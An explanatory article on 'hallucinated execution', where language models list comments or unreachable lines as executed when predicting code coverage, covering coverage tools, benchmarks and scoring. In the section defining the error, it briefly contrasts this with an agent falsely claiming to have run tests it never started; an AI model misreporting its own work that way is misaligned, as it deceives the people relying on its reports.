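# Hallucinated execution: why language models report that non-executable lines were run, and how to measure it

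## What is hallucinated execution?

Hallucinated execution is an error in which a large language model, asked which lines of a program will run on a given input, includes a line that cannot run, such as a comment or a statement that comes after the function has returned. The task of naming these lines without running the program is called *coverage prediction*. Programmers normally get this information from a coverage tool, which records the lines reached during a real run, so researchers can check a model's answer line by line against what happened.

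A short Python function is enough to show the error and the mistakes that people could confuse with it:

```
1  def label(x):
2      """Return a word for a number."""
3      # zero gets its own word
4      if x == 0:
5          return "zero"
6      else:
7          y = x * 2
8          return "other"
9      print("done")
```

Suppose a program loads this function and then calls `label(25)`. Python compares 25 with 0, finds them unequal, moves to the second branch, doubles 25 and returns "other". The nine lines fall into four classes.

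| Class | Lines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | 1, 4, 7, 8 | Python carried out an instruction on each |
| Missed | 5 | Another input, `label(0)`, would run it |
| Unreachable | 9 | Both branches return first, whatever the input |
| Non-executable | 2, 3, 6 | The line has no instruction of its own |

Line 1 is among the executed lines even though the call seems to begin at line 4. According to *Compound statements*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, a function definition is an executable statement. Running it ties the name `label` to a function object, but the body runs only when the function is called. Line 1 therefore runs when the program defines the function, before it is called with 25. The *FAQ and other help* page for Coverage.py, a coverage tool for Python, also explains that definition lines count as run even if no test ever calls the function.

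On line 6, by contrast, execution does pass to the branch under `else:`, but `else` itself checks no condition and performs no action, because the comparison on line 4 has already determined which branch runs. A proposal on Python's bug tracker classifies `else` as "pure syntax" for that reason. Coverage tools differ in how they treat a few such lines, but most would not count lines 2, 3 and 6.

The term "dead code" is ambiguous. Many programmers would use it for code whose result goes unused. Line 7 fits that definition because it stores 50 in `y` and nothing reads `y`. Others use the term only for code that can never run, such as line 9. "Unreachable" is a safer word for line 9, because line 7 does run. Calling `label(None)` would show this. The call would get past the comparison and then crash on line 7, because Python cannot multiply `None` by 2.

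### Asking a model which lines run

A coverage tool observes which lines run as the code executes. A language model reads the function and the call as text and writes a list of line numbers without running the code, so no variable `x` ever holds 25. Line 3 contains nothing to run, so an interpreter could not execute it, but a model can list it as easily as line 4.

*Predicting Code Coverage without Execution* (Tufano, Chandel and colleagues, 2023) proposed coverage prediction as a benchmark task for language models. Given a function and a test, the model outputs one symbol per statement, marking it as executed, missed or unreachable. The paper illustrates the task with a Java method much like `label`. Three branches each return a word, and no call can reach the last statement, which returns "impossible".

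DexBench, the benchmark in *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026), instead gives the model a numbered Python program and has it list every executable line that runs at least once. For `label(25)`, the right answer would be 1, 4, 7, 8. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) narrows the task to one statement at a time, and the model judges whether it runs for the given input.

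The form of the question affects which mistakes can show up. If the questioner picks the line, a model can hallucinate execution only when that line cannot run. When asked to list the lines that ran, the model can include a non-executable line that the questioner never mentioned.

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, tracking a program's values from one statement to the next. *Show Your Work* (2021) introduced an early version of this, the "scratchpad", and found that models predicted the output of Python programs far better when they first wrote down the intermediate states.

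### The error and its neighbours

Hallucinated execution is a model's report that a line ran when the line is non-executable or unreachable. In `label`, only lines 2, 3, 6 and 9 can be hallucinated in this way, whatever the input. An answer containing line 3 is therefore wrong for any value of `x`, but a reader has to know that `x` is 25 to tell that an answer containing line 5 is wrong. Hallucinated execution is also a false statement about the program, unlike an agent's false claim about its own actions, such as having run tests that it never started.

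The other ways to get coverage wrong look similar on the page.

| Error | Answer for `label(25)` | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated execution (non-executable line) | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 | Line 3 is a comment |
| Hallucinated execution (unreachable line) | 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 | The function returned on line 8 |
| Wrong branch | 1, 4, 5 | The model took 25 == 0 to be true |
| Omitted line | 1, 4, 8 | Line 7 ran |
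| Misreported answer | 1, 4, 8, after reasoning that reached 1, 4, 7, 8 | The model lost line 7 while writing the final list |

A model that chooses the wrong branch has misjudged the condition. Every line in the answer 1, 4, 5 can run, and the answer would be correct for `label(0)`. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, found real cases when they asked four reasoning models to predict the output of programs. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded two neighbouring characters of a string as equal when they were not.

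Omission is the opposite error, in which the model leaves out something that happened. Hasanov and colleagues use the label "Skipping Statements" only for lines missing from within a basic block, a stretch of code that runs straight through without branching. Lines 7 and 8 form such a block, so any successful run that includes one must include the other. A line whose result goes unused, like line 7, seems easy to omit, although that is a guess.

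The last two rows of the table contain the same list, so they can only be told apart by reading the reasoning. Abdollahi and colleagues give an example in which Gemini worked correctly through every step to the string "aaayyyaba" and then wrote "aaayyyaab" as its result. A copying mistake like this can look like hallucinated execution. If a model reaches 1, 4, 7, 8 in its reasoning and then writes 1, 4, 6, 8, a scorer who sees only the list will find a non-executable line in it and won't know that the model miscopied its result. Hasanov and colleagues sorted the models' failures by reading the reasoning, which makes their categories more informative than a comparison of lists, but also more dependent on the reader's judgement.

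They call the non-executable case "Hallucination", meaning that a model "marks non-executable lines as executed". It was the most common failure in coverage prediction for three of the four models they inspected. Other researchers use the word for different things. Abdollahi and colleagues use it for a result disconnected from the real execution, such as when Claude Sonnet 4 invented large numbers instead of computing them, or when Gemini declared that a slow but working program would hit a time limit.

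Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a much broader definition in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes*, their study of automated program repair. They delete blank lines, comments and lines containing only braces from both the predicted and observed sets of lines, then count any prediction that doesn't match exactly as an "understanding hallucination". Under this rule, the results for `label(25)` nearly reverse. The answer 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 becomes correct because the comment is removed before scoring, while 1, 4, 8 becomes a hallucination. Hallucination rates from these studies therefore measure different things and should not be compared directly.

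The four impossible lines in `label` also differ in how strongly they suggest a misunderstanding. A programmer might say loosely that `label(25)` "goes through the else", and a model that lists line 6 could be following that usage while judging the program's behaviour correctly. Listing a comment is harder to excuse, at least when the prompt specifies executable lines, as DexBench's does. Listing line 9 can only be a mistake about how Python works, because it implies that the function continued after it had returned.

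### Why a false line matters

If a developer can run the program, a coverage tool will give a better answer than any model. Prediction is of interest when running the program is slow or impossible, and Tufano and colleagues list several such cases. A developer on a large project may want to know what a new test covers before a long build finishes. Measuring coverage also requires the whole program, but a code-generation service may receive only the fragment sent by the programmer's editor. Prediction could also let an editor mark lines as covered while the programmer is still typing.

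None of these settings has the coverage record that would expose a line falsely reported as run. Tufano and colleagues describe two systems they deployed in which such an error could do damage. One highlights in green, inside the editor, the lines that a test will supposedly cover. If line 9 were marked green, the programmer would think that a test runs a statement that no test can run, and could miss the more useful fact that the statement is a leftover or a bug.

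The other system generates tests and returns them once their predicted coverage is high enough. Suppose it counts lines 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 as the lines to cover and requires 80 per cent coverage. The call `label(25)` actually covers four of the six, or 67 per cent. One hallucinated line raises the prediction to five of six, or 83 per cent, and the system stops generating tests even though none has run line 5.

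Coverage prediction is also used in fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes. *Fuzzwise* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language-model predictor called CodePilot to estimate which lines each candidate input would cover. The tool then prompts a model for new inputs aimed at the lines still marked as uncovered. A line falsely marked as covered would make an input look more valuable than it is. If the predictor instead marks line 9 as merely uncovered, the tool may keep requesting inputs to reach it, even though no input does.

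The harm done by a line falsely reported as executed depends on the kind of line. A simple filter can strip comments from an answer before anyone uses it, as Cai and colleagues do, so that hallucinated comments don't distort anything. Unreachable lines are harder to remove because finding them requires some control-flow analysis.

Hallucinated execution also matters for a second reason, which a filter does not address: people increasingly ask models to explain programs as well as write them, and explaining a bug largely means describing what ran and in what order. Cai and colleagues asked models to repair 832 bugs in Java projects and to predict which lines the failing tests would execute. More accurate predictions generally went with successful repairs, though some models repaired a bug after mispredicting the lines, and others predicted the lines well but failed to repair the bug. This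 is some evidence that predicting execution and repairing bugs draw on the same understanding. It is little evidence about hallucinated comments in particular, because the filter had already removed them.

Checking only the predicted output would not reveal the problem, because a model can correctly predict that `label(25)` returns "other" and still list line 3 or line 9 among the lines that ran. The four models that Abdollahi and colleagues tested predicted outcomes correctly 85 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. The researchers examined the reasoning only where the final answer was wrong, so they would not have read a trace that included an impossible line but reached the right output.

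## How do coverage tools decide which lines ran?

A coverage tool compares two sets of line numbers. The first contains the lines that could have run, taken from the compiled program, and the second contains the lines that did run, recorded during a real run. Lines in the first set but not the second count as missed. A comment is in neither set, so it does not appear in the result. Benchmarks for coverage prediction use the second set as their ground truth, so the tool's rules about what belongs in each set also determine which of a model's answers count as hallucinated.

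### From source text to line numbers

Python compiles a source file to bytecode, a sequence of small instructions that the interpreter then executes. Line 7 of `label`, `y = x * 2`, becomes instructions that load `x`, load 2, multiply them and store the result in `y`. The compiler also stores a line table, which links stretches of bytecode to source lines. *PEP 626* (Shannon, 2020), the proposal behind Python's current rules for line numbers, specifies that each entry a tool reads from the table gives the start and end positions of a stretch of bytecode and a line number, or no number if the instructions correspond to no particular line.

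Comments and blank lines leave nothing in the bytecode, so line 3 of `label` has no entry in the line number table. According to Coverage.py's documentation, the tool reads this table to find the executable lines, then analyzes the source to leave out "things like docstrings".

The table does not always follow the layout of the source. Ned Batchelder (2020), the author of Coverage.py, gave an example on a Python mailing list:

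```
1  a = (
2      1
3  )
```

Python 3.8 compiles this to an instruction that loads the number and one that stores it in `a`. The load belongs to line 2 and the store to line 1, so the interpreter reports line 2 before line 1 when the code runs. It never reports line 3, because a closing bracket has no instruction.

### Recording the run

Coverage.py traditionally uses a Python hook called `sys.settrace` to register a function that the interpreter calls for each line it executes. The function records the file and line number. These calls slow the program. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger (2023), in *SlipCover*, found that Coverage.py added 30 to 260 per cent to the running time of nine Python programs and test suites. They also registered a function that recorded nothing, and that alone produced 42 to 99 per cent of Coverage.py's overhead. Python 3.12 added a faster hook, `sys.monitoring`,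 which lets Coverage.py switch off the event for a line after the line first runs.

SlipCover, the tool that Hasanov and colleagues used for DexBench, edits the bytecode instead. It reads the line numbers stored with the bytecode and inserts a short piece of code, called a probe, before each line's instructions. The first time a probe runs, it records the line as covered. After that it only increments a counter, and when the counter passes a threshold, SlipCover makes the program jump over all the probes that have already recorded their lines. The median slowdown in the same experiments was 5 per cent.

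Branches need an extra step because an `if` without an `else` has two outcomes, but only one has code to put a probe in. SlipCover adds the missing `else` to its own copy of the program's syntax tree before compiling it, and marks each branch with a placeholder that it later turns into a probe. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger decided against finding branches from the bytecode alone because the compiler rearranges jumps so much that matching them to the source is difficult or impossible.

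JaCoCo, a popular coverage tool for Java, also puts probes into bytecode. When Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger inspected a small program that JaCoCo had instrumented, they found that it recorded coverage in an array of true-or-false values, each standing for a portion of the code. A probe sets its value to true when execution reaches that portion. The recording added little overhead because the compiler that translates bytecode to machine code during the run had moved it out of the program's loop.

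All these methods can produce a set of lines without order or repetition, so a line in a loop body appears once even if it runs a thousand times. The set depends on when recording starts. According to the Coverage.py FAQ, programmers who start the tool from their own code should do so before importing the modules that define their functions. If a benchmark's script imported `label` first and started recording just before the call `label(25)`, the recording would miss line 1, the definition line, which runs during the import. The ground truth would then be 4, 7, 8 instead of 1, 4, 7, 8, and a model that correctly listed line 1 would be marked wrong.

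### Where "executable" is a convention

In most cases, a line counts as executable if it has an instruction. Coverage.py's test suite is a good place to see the other cases, because it lists the expected executable lines for many tiny programs, some of them deliberately unusual.

A function's docstring produces no instruction, but a docstring at the top of a file does, because Python stores the text in a variable called `__doc__` as the file runs. Coverage.py leaves out both. For a stray string further down that looks like a docstring but isn't one, its tests accept a result with or without the line. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger describe no rule for docstrings in SlipCover, which places its line probes wherever the bytecode has a line number. Anyone using SlipCover to benchmark whole files would do well to check whether it counts a docstring on the first line.

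Shannon lists five keywords that do not count as executable code for tracing: `else`, `finally`, `global`, `nonlocal` and `del`. (With `del`, the expression to be deleted counts instead.) Every other keyword counts, including `try`, so a line containing only `try:` produces an event, while a line containing only `finally:` does not. Few programmers would guess this difference from the meaning of the two words, and there is little reason to expect a model to guess it.

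**Function headers.** Coverage.py counts only the first line of a function header that spans several lines. If the function has a decorator, a line starting with `@` that modifies the function below it, Python 3.7 reported only the decorator as executed. Python 3.8 began to report the `def` line too. According to the Coverage.py FAQ, recording a run under one version and producing the report under the other can cause a discrepancy.

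**Statements over several lines.** Here the two Python tools disagree. Coverage.py counts statements, and assigns each one to a single line, normally its first. SlipCover counts lines. Take a call laid out like this:

```
1  total = add(
2      first(),
3      second(),
4  )
```

Coverage.py counts only line 1 as executable here. SlipCover also counts lines 2 and 3, because each has its own instructions, but not the closing bracket. A model that answers 1, 2, 3 would match SlipCover's ground truth exactly, but under Coverage.py's it would have reported two non-executable lines.

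SlipCover's rule can also reveal unexecuted lines that the statement rule hides. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger give a dictionary in which one value is 666 if a condition holds and, on the next line, 999 if it does not. The condition holds, so the line with 999 never runs. SlipCover reports that line as not covered, while Coverage.py treats the whole dictionary as a single statement that ran. Hasanov and colleagues describe their SlipCover data as "statement coverage", but Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger use that term for what Coverage.py does and SlipCover does not. The distinction makes no difference for programs with one statement per line, but a reader who took the term literally would expect the wrong labels for other programs.

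**Exclusions.** Programmers can make Coverage.py ignore a line by adding a comment such as `# pragma: no cover`. The tool also ignores some lines by default, and its change history shows that this list has grown. Version 7.10.0, released in July 2025, began to exclude lines consisting of `...`, a placeholder for an empty function body. These lines can run, and earlier versions counted them as executable. Version 7.10.1, released three days later, also excluded all code under `if TYPE_CHECKING:`.

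### Is line 9 missed, or does it vanish?

Whether Coverage.py reports an unreachable line as missed depends on the version of Python. Its test suite includes a function with an assignment directly after a `return`. Before Python 3.10, the expected report lists the assignment as missed. From 3.10 on, the compiler generates no bytecode for statements after a `return`, so the report omits the assignment, as it would a comment. Line 9 of `label` comes after an `if` statement, not directly after a `return`, but no path leads to it, so the report omits it too. Coverage.py dropped support for Python 3.9 in October 2025, so current versions of the tool leave out line 9.

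Neither report marks the line as unreachable. The Python 3.9 report lists it with line 5, an ordinary missed line, and the Python 3.10 report omits it, along with the comment on line 3.

In 2019, Python's developers argued over how to treat code under `if 0:`, a condition that is never true. A contributor writing as scoder (2019) held that code that exists but does not run should count as uncovered, even if the compiler can tell in advance that it will never run. Batchelder, posting as nedbat (2019), pointed out that if the compiler stopped removing such code, its lines would count as misses and people's coverage percentages would fall.

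In a separate exchange, Batchelder tried to work out the principle behind the newer behaviour. He guessed that lines after a `return` are dropped because they are not in the path of execution, while the line `if 0:` stays because execution does reach it. He also remarked that "tracing has long depended on the optimizer's transformations", which seems the most accurate description. Coverage.py's set of executable lines depends partly on what a particular compiler happens to remove. Current reports don't reflect scoder's view, though it is arguably closer to what a programmer means by "not covered".

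### The annotated report

The same recorded run can also look different depending on the report. Coverage.py can print a copy of the source with marks in front of the lines. Its *Text annotation* page defines the marks as `>` for executed, `!` for missed and `-` for excluded, but doesn't cover lines that are none of these. The code that writes the report leaves blank lines and comments unmarked and marks a bare `else:` according to the next executable statement. Any other line that is not a statement in its own right gets the mark of the last statement before it.

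That last rule makes sense for the second and third lines of a long statement, but it applies equally to docstrings and to code that the compiler has removed. Working through the program by hand for `label(25)` on Python 3.10 or later gives this:

```
> def label(x):
>     """Return a word for a number."""
      # zero gets its own word
>     if x == 0:
!         return "zero"
>     else:
>         y = x * 2
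>         return "other"
>     print("done")
```

Of the four lines in `label` that cannot run, three carry the mark for "executed", including the `print` that no input can reach. The marks aren't even stable. For `label(0)` the `else:` and the `print` would both get `!`, because the statements that determine their marks did not run. The docstring would keep its `>`. (The sample on the *Text annotation* page shows a docstring with no mark, which does not agree with the code.)

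Tufano and colleagues made the labels for CoverageEval, their coverage-prediction dataset, by running each test under Coverage.py and extracting the labels from a report that marks each source line. They do not name the report format, but `>`, `!` and `-` are the marks used in Coverage.py's annotated report, and they prompt the model to imitate a terminal printing a file with `>` and `!` in front of its lines.

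CoverageEval also uses `-` differently from Coverage.py, to mark unreachable code rather than lines that the programmer excluded. The dataset has 20,037 executed symbols, 1,734 missed ones and no `-`, from which the paper concludes that it contains no unreachable code. That may well be true of short, hand-written solutions to programming problems. But if the labels come from the annotated report, the count would be zero even if the dataset had unreachable code, because Coverage.py does not use `-` to mark unreachable lines.

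Docstrings are a more serious problem. Each method in the dataset includes its docstring, and every line of the method has a symbol, but no symbol means "not executable". Tufano and colleagues do not say how they handled docstrings, comments or blank lines. The dataset averages about 19 symbols per test, while the sample method printed in the paper has only seven lines of code and a longer docstring, so docstring lines appear to be counted, most of them presumably as executed. If they are, a model that marks a docstring as executed earns credit on CoverageEval, while the same answer about the same program would count as a hallucination on DexBench.

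### Errors in the record itself

Conventions aside, the record is sometimes simply wrong. Shannon documents a case in which Python 3.9 itself reported a line that had not run:

```
0  def spam(a):
1      if a:
2          eggs()
3      else:
4          pass
```

When `a` is true, execution reaches line 2 but not line 4. Python 3.9 still generated an event for line 4, so a tool relying on these events would have recorded the `pass` as executed. Python 3.9 also missed lines that did run. For three `pass` statements in a row, it generated an event only for the last. Python 3.10 fixed both errors. Ground truth collected on an older interpreter can therefore contain the error that a benchmark is meant to detect, and a model that traced `spam` correctly would be marked down.

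Coverage.py has had a similar fault. Until version 7.13.1, released in December 2025, its JSON report listed the docstring at the top of a file as an executed line, although its other reports did not. JSON is the easiest format for a script to read, so it is a natural choice for building a dataset. The fault would not have affected `label`, because its docstring belongs to a function.

Other entries in Coverage.py's change log describe code that was wrongly reported as missed. Python 3.14 moved type annotations into separate pieces of code that rarely run, and Coverage.py marked them as missing until a release in December 2024 made it ignore them. A fix in August 2025 addressed reports that could show branches as missing when they had run, but the problem remained on Python 3.9. The change log lists only faults that people noticed and reported, so it can't show how often errors occur, though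 they are probably rare for short benchmark functions.

Running two coverage tools on the same program and examining every disagreement can reveal more errors. In a comparison by Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, SlipCover found a branch in `if x > 0: print("positive")` that Coverage.py missed. Coverage.py detects a branch when execution moves from one line to another, and this statement is all on one line. Agreement between the two tools would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the same compiler and its line numbers, and an error there could affect both.

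### What a benchmark has to publish

To reproduce a set of labels, another researcher needs the coverage tool's name and version, the interpreter's implementation and version, and the rule for non-executable lines. They also need the report format, any exclusions, and the point at which recording started.

Papers vary in how fully they document their coverage measurements. Tufano and colleagues give the exact command they ran, but not the version of Coverage.py or Python, and they state no rule for docstrings. Cai and colleagues state their filtering rule, and they were right to apply it to both sets of lines, since filtering only one set would itself create mismatches. Hasanov and colleagues name SlipCover as their tool and have released their code and data, so others can at least inspect the labels.

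The most useful addition would be a second list for each program, showing all its executable lines alongside those that ran. A scorer who finds line 3 or line 5 in a model's answer for `label(25)` could then see that line 3 was never executable and that line 5 was executable but did not run. The current ground truth shows only that neither line ran. Unreachable lines would need a third list, made by hand or by control-flow analysis, because the coverage tool no longer lists them on a current version of Python.

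## How are a model's answers scored?

The usual scores for coverage prediction depend on how many lines the model got wrong, not on what those lines contain. Reporting a comment as executed therefore lowers the score as much as reporting the wrong branch, and under some scoring rules it doesn't lower the score at all.

### CoverageEval

The earliest of these benchmarks, CoverageEval, dates from 2023. Tufano and colleagues built it from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems for testing code generation (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). Each problem has a single test with several assertions, which together may run most of the solution. Tufano and colleagues split these into 1,160 tests with one assertion each, which made the task harder because one assertion can leave whole branches unexecuted. They left out the tests that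 still ran every line and compared four models on the remaining 478.

The prompt that worked best had the model imitate a terminal. It allows only the symbols `>` and `!`, not the `-` that the task definition provides for unreachable code. A model that correctly judged a statement unreachable would have had to mark it `!`, just as it would mark any line the test didn't run.

The missing symbol did not affect the scores, because the labels contain no `-` either. But without `-` labels, CoverageEval could not measure how often a model reports unreachable code as executed. It also could not measure this for comments, because it has no symbol for non-executable lines.

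GPT-4 did best. With up to six worked examples in the prompt, it got the whole sequence of symbols right in 30 per cent of cases. With one example, it labelled 91 per cent of statements and 23 per cent of branch statements correctly. (The paper gives some of its results inconsistently. GPT-4's exact-match score without examples is 25.75 per cent in the results table, 24.75 in the text and 10.46 in the conclusion.)

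GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude are long out of date, but their results show how far two scores can diverge. Without examples, both labelled 84.47 per cent of statements correctly. According to the results table, GPT-4 got the whole sequence right in about 26 per cent of cases and Claude in 4 per cent, so GPT-4's mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer answers.

High statement scores are also easy to get. Marking every line as executed would be right for 92 per cent of all the symbols in CoverageEval. That figure can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 91 per cent, because the models answered only the 478 harder cases. Those cases contain all 1,734 missed symbols, or 3.6 per case, and the average test in the full dataset has about 19 symbols. If the harder cases are of average length, marking everything as executed would be right for about 81 per cent of their symbols, only about three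 points below GPT-4's 84 per cent without examples. The estimate would be higher if the harder cases are longer, as programs with branches probably are.

The branch score of 23 per cent is well below chance, since random guessing between two symbols should get about half of the branch statements right. Tufano and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of reasoning about conditions, but that would better explain a score near 50 per cent.

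*CodeFlow* (2024), which describes a model trained specifically to predict coverage, also uses exact match and a branch score. Its prompt for GPT-4 follows the one used for CoverageEval.

### One statement at a time

In REval, the benchmark in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, the model answers yes or no to a question about a single statement. REval's 3,152 problems come from HumanEval and from ClassEval, a collection of hand-written Python classes.

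To choose the statements, the researchers divided each program into basic blocks and prioritised the last statement of each block, since execution can branch from there. In the example function `label`, this would favour lines 4, 5 and 8. Line 3 is a comment, which belongs to no block, so the benchmark would never include a question about it. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can tell which branch runs.

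The 15 models averaged 61 per cent accuracy on this question, where random guessing would score about 50. GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher than the others, at 88.4 per cent.

REval also has three follow-up questions. The model predicts a variable's value and type after the statement, the next statement to run, and the program's output. An "incremental consistency" score combines all four answers:

| Questions answered correctly | Score |
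|---|---|
| All four | 1 |
| Coverage, variable and next statement | 1/2 |
| Coverage and variable | 1/4 |
| Coverage only | 1/8 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

The average of this score over all problems, multiplied by 100, was 42.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10.3 for the average model. A model that gets the output right but the coverage question wrong gets no points. Of the scores described here, only this one penalises a correct output combined with a wrong account of the execution, but it checks one selected statement rather than a whole list.

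### The common formulas

The other scores come from four counts. Let *h* be the number of lines in both the model's answer and the coverage record, *f* the number the model falsely reports, *o* the number it omits, and *r* the number it correctly leaves out.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if *f* = *o* = 0, otherwise 0 | Whether the whole answer is right |
| Statement accuracy | (*h* + *r*) / (*h* + *f* + *o* + *r*) | Share of lines with the right label |
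| Branch accuracy | The same, for branch statements only | Share of branch statements with the right label |
| Precision | *h* / (*h* + *f*) | Share of reported lines that ran |
| Recall | *h* / (*h* + *o*) | Share of executed lines that the model reported |
| F1 | 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *o*) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Jaccard similarity | *h* / (*h* + *f* + *o*) | Overlap between the answer and the record |

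F1 and Jaccard similarity always rank two answers in the same order, because Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1). Neither formula contains *r*, so a model gets no credit for correctly leaving lines out. Cai and colleagues chose F1 as their main score for this reason.

Accuracy does depend on *r*, and it can differ widely from F1. On REval's coverage question, Google's small Gemma-2B model had an accuracy of 53 per cent but an F1 of only 31. If "executed" is the positive class, these figures imply that about four in five of its correct answers were "not executed". Accuracy alone would not show that the model identified few of the statements that did run.

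### Three wrong answers with the same score

The correct answer for `label(25)` is 1, 4, 7, 8. Consider three wrong answers, each with one extra line:

- A = {1, 3, 4, 7, 8} adds a comment.
- B = {1, 4, 7, 8, 9} adds the `print` that no input can reach.
- C = {1, 4, 5, 7, 8} adds a line that would run for `label(0)`.

For all three answers, *h* is 4, *f* is 1 and *o* is 0, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8, recall is 4/4 = 1, F1 is 8/9 ≈ 0.89 and Jaccard similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. None is an exact match. The scores are the same even though A includes a line with nothing to run, B implies that the function continued after returning, and C implies that both branches ran in a single call.

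Statement accuracy depends on which lines the scorer counts. Over all nine lines of `label`, each answer scores 8/9. If the scorer counts only the lines that Coverage.py treats as executable on a current version of Python (1, 4, 5, 7 and 8), A and B score 100 per cent, because lines 3 and 9, which can never run, are excluded. Only C is marked down, to 80 per cent, although its extra line could have run on another input.

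Cai and colleagues filter out comments before scoring, which likewise gives A a score of 1 on every measure and does not change the scores of B and C.

A similar problem arises with call graphs, which show which functions call which others. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the calls a program makes when it runs, and compared the predictions with the calls a tracer recorded. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average recall of 82 per cent and a precision of 66 per cent, so roughly a third of the calls it predicted were not in the record.

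Li and colleagues then read a sample of these false calls. Some were in a branch that the input did not take, like line 5 in answer C. Others came from a difference in format. When a program created an object, the model listed the bare class name as a called function, while the tracer recorded the call under another name or not at all. Li and colleagues point out that a stricter output format would remove these mismatches without changing the model's abilities. Both kinds count as false calls when precision is calculated. A bare `else:` in a coverage answer may be another such mismatch, if the model worked out which path the program took but used a looser definition of a line that ran.

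### The best of several answers

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so researchers often sample several. The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating a larger number of answers, n, and counting the correct ones, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong, and the final score is the average over all problems. If 2 out of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

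DexBench combines pass@k with exact match, so a model gets full marks at k = 5 if at least one of its five lists is exactly right. Suppose a model answers `label(25)` five times, giving answer A four times and the correct answer once. Its pass@5 is 1, even though four of its five answers include a comment among the executed lines.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. This can be realistic for generated code, because a programmer can run the tests and keep a version that passes. For coverage prediction, the oracle would be the coverage record, and anyone who has that record doesn't need a prediction. Pass@1 is therefore closer to what a user would experience.

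The choice of k can also influence which settings researchers choose for a model. Chen and colleagues found that higher sampling temperatures, which make answers more varied, work best for large k. Settings chosen to maximise pass@5 could therefore make a typical single answer worse, and possibly add false lines to it.

### A separate rate for each kind of line

One way to separate answers A, B and C is to count false reports by kind of line. The hallucinated-line rate for non-executable lines is the number of such lines that the model reports as executed, divided by the number in the program. A second rate is the same fraction for unreachable lines. A third, for missed lines, is a comparison, because reporting a missed line as executed is an ordinary mistake about the input rather than hallucinated execution.

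| Answer | F1 | F1 after removing comments | Non-executable lines reported | Unreachable lines reported | Missed lines reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Each hallucinated-line rate is 1 minus the specificity for one kind of line. Specificity is the share of negatives that a classifier identifies correctly, *r* / (*r* + *f*). Anglin (2026) points out in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that precision and recall give no information about this share. Specificity over the whole program would not distinguish the three answers, since it is 4/5 for all of them.

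The three rates need to appear together with recall, because a model that returns an empty list reports no false lines and would score a perfect zero on all of them.

CoverageEval, REval and DexBench do not report such rates. The procedure below combines methods from several fields and is not an established standard.

The prompt should define which lines count as executed. The DexBench prompt uses the term "executable line numbers" without defining it, so a model has to infer the tool's conventions. A clearer prompt would tell the model to leave out blank lines, comments, docstrings and lines containing only `else:` or `finally:`, and would say whether to include lines that run when the function is defined. If a model still lists line 6 of `label`, it has failed to follow the rule, and a different definition of "executed" can't explain the error. Testing the same programs with and without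 the rule would show how much of the error comes from unstated conventions.

Every line also needs a label, so the tester needs lists of the executable and unreachable lines as well as the coverage record. The tester should count comments, docstrings and bare keywords separately within the non-executable lines, because a pooled rate depends heavily on how many of each the programs contain. Suppose a model reports all 12 lines of one program's docstring but none of the two comments in each of three other programs. Its pooled rate is 12 out of 18, or 67 per cent. Averaging the four programs' rates instead gives 25 per cent.

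Unreachable lines are the scarcest kind because short, hand-written solutions rarely contain any, so a tester has to add them. *DCE-LLM* (2025), a study of dead-code removal, inserted unreachable patterns into programs and scored their detection separately from that of unused code. For coverage prediction, a tester could similarly add a statement after a `return`, a `raise`, or an `if` and `else` that both return, as in `label`.

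Planting takes some care in Python, because even a statement that never runs can change the program. An assignment to `x` after a `return` makes `x` a local variable throughout the function, so an earlier line that reads a global `x` can crash. A `yield` in the same place turns the function into a generator. A plain `print` is safer. Running each program before and after planting would show whether its output or coverage changed.

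A planted line may also look out of place, and a model could learn to leave out odd lines without working out whether they run. To check for this, the tester can make a second version of the program with the statement moved to where it does run. A model that understands the program should report the statement only in the second version.

Finally, each program needs several answers, all of which should be scored. In the earlier example of four A answers and one correct answer, the model had 15 chances to report a non-executable line and did so four times, a rate of 27 per cent. For the comment on line 3 alone, the rate is 80 per cent. The share of answers with at least one hallucinated line is also useful to report, because a user sees whole answers. The confidence that a model states in its answer is a different quantity from these frequencies and needs to be measured separately.

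### How many programs are enough?

A measured rate is an estimate, and the most common error bars work badly when the rate is close to zero, as hallucinated-line rates may often be. The usual 95 per cent interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n), where n is the number of lines of that kind. If a model reports none of 100 comments as run, this interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are also unreliable in less extreme cases. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time.

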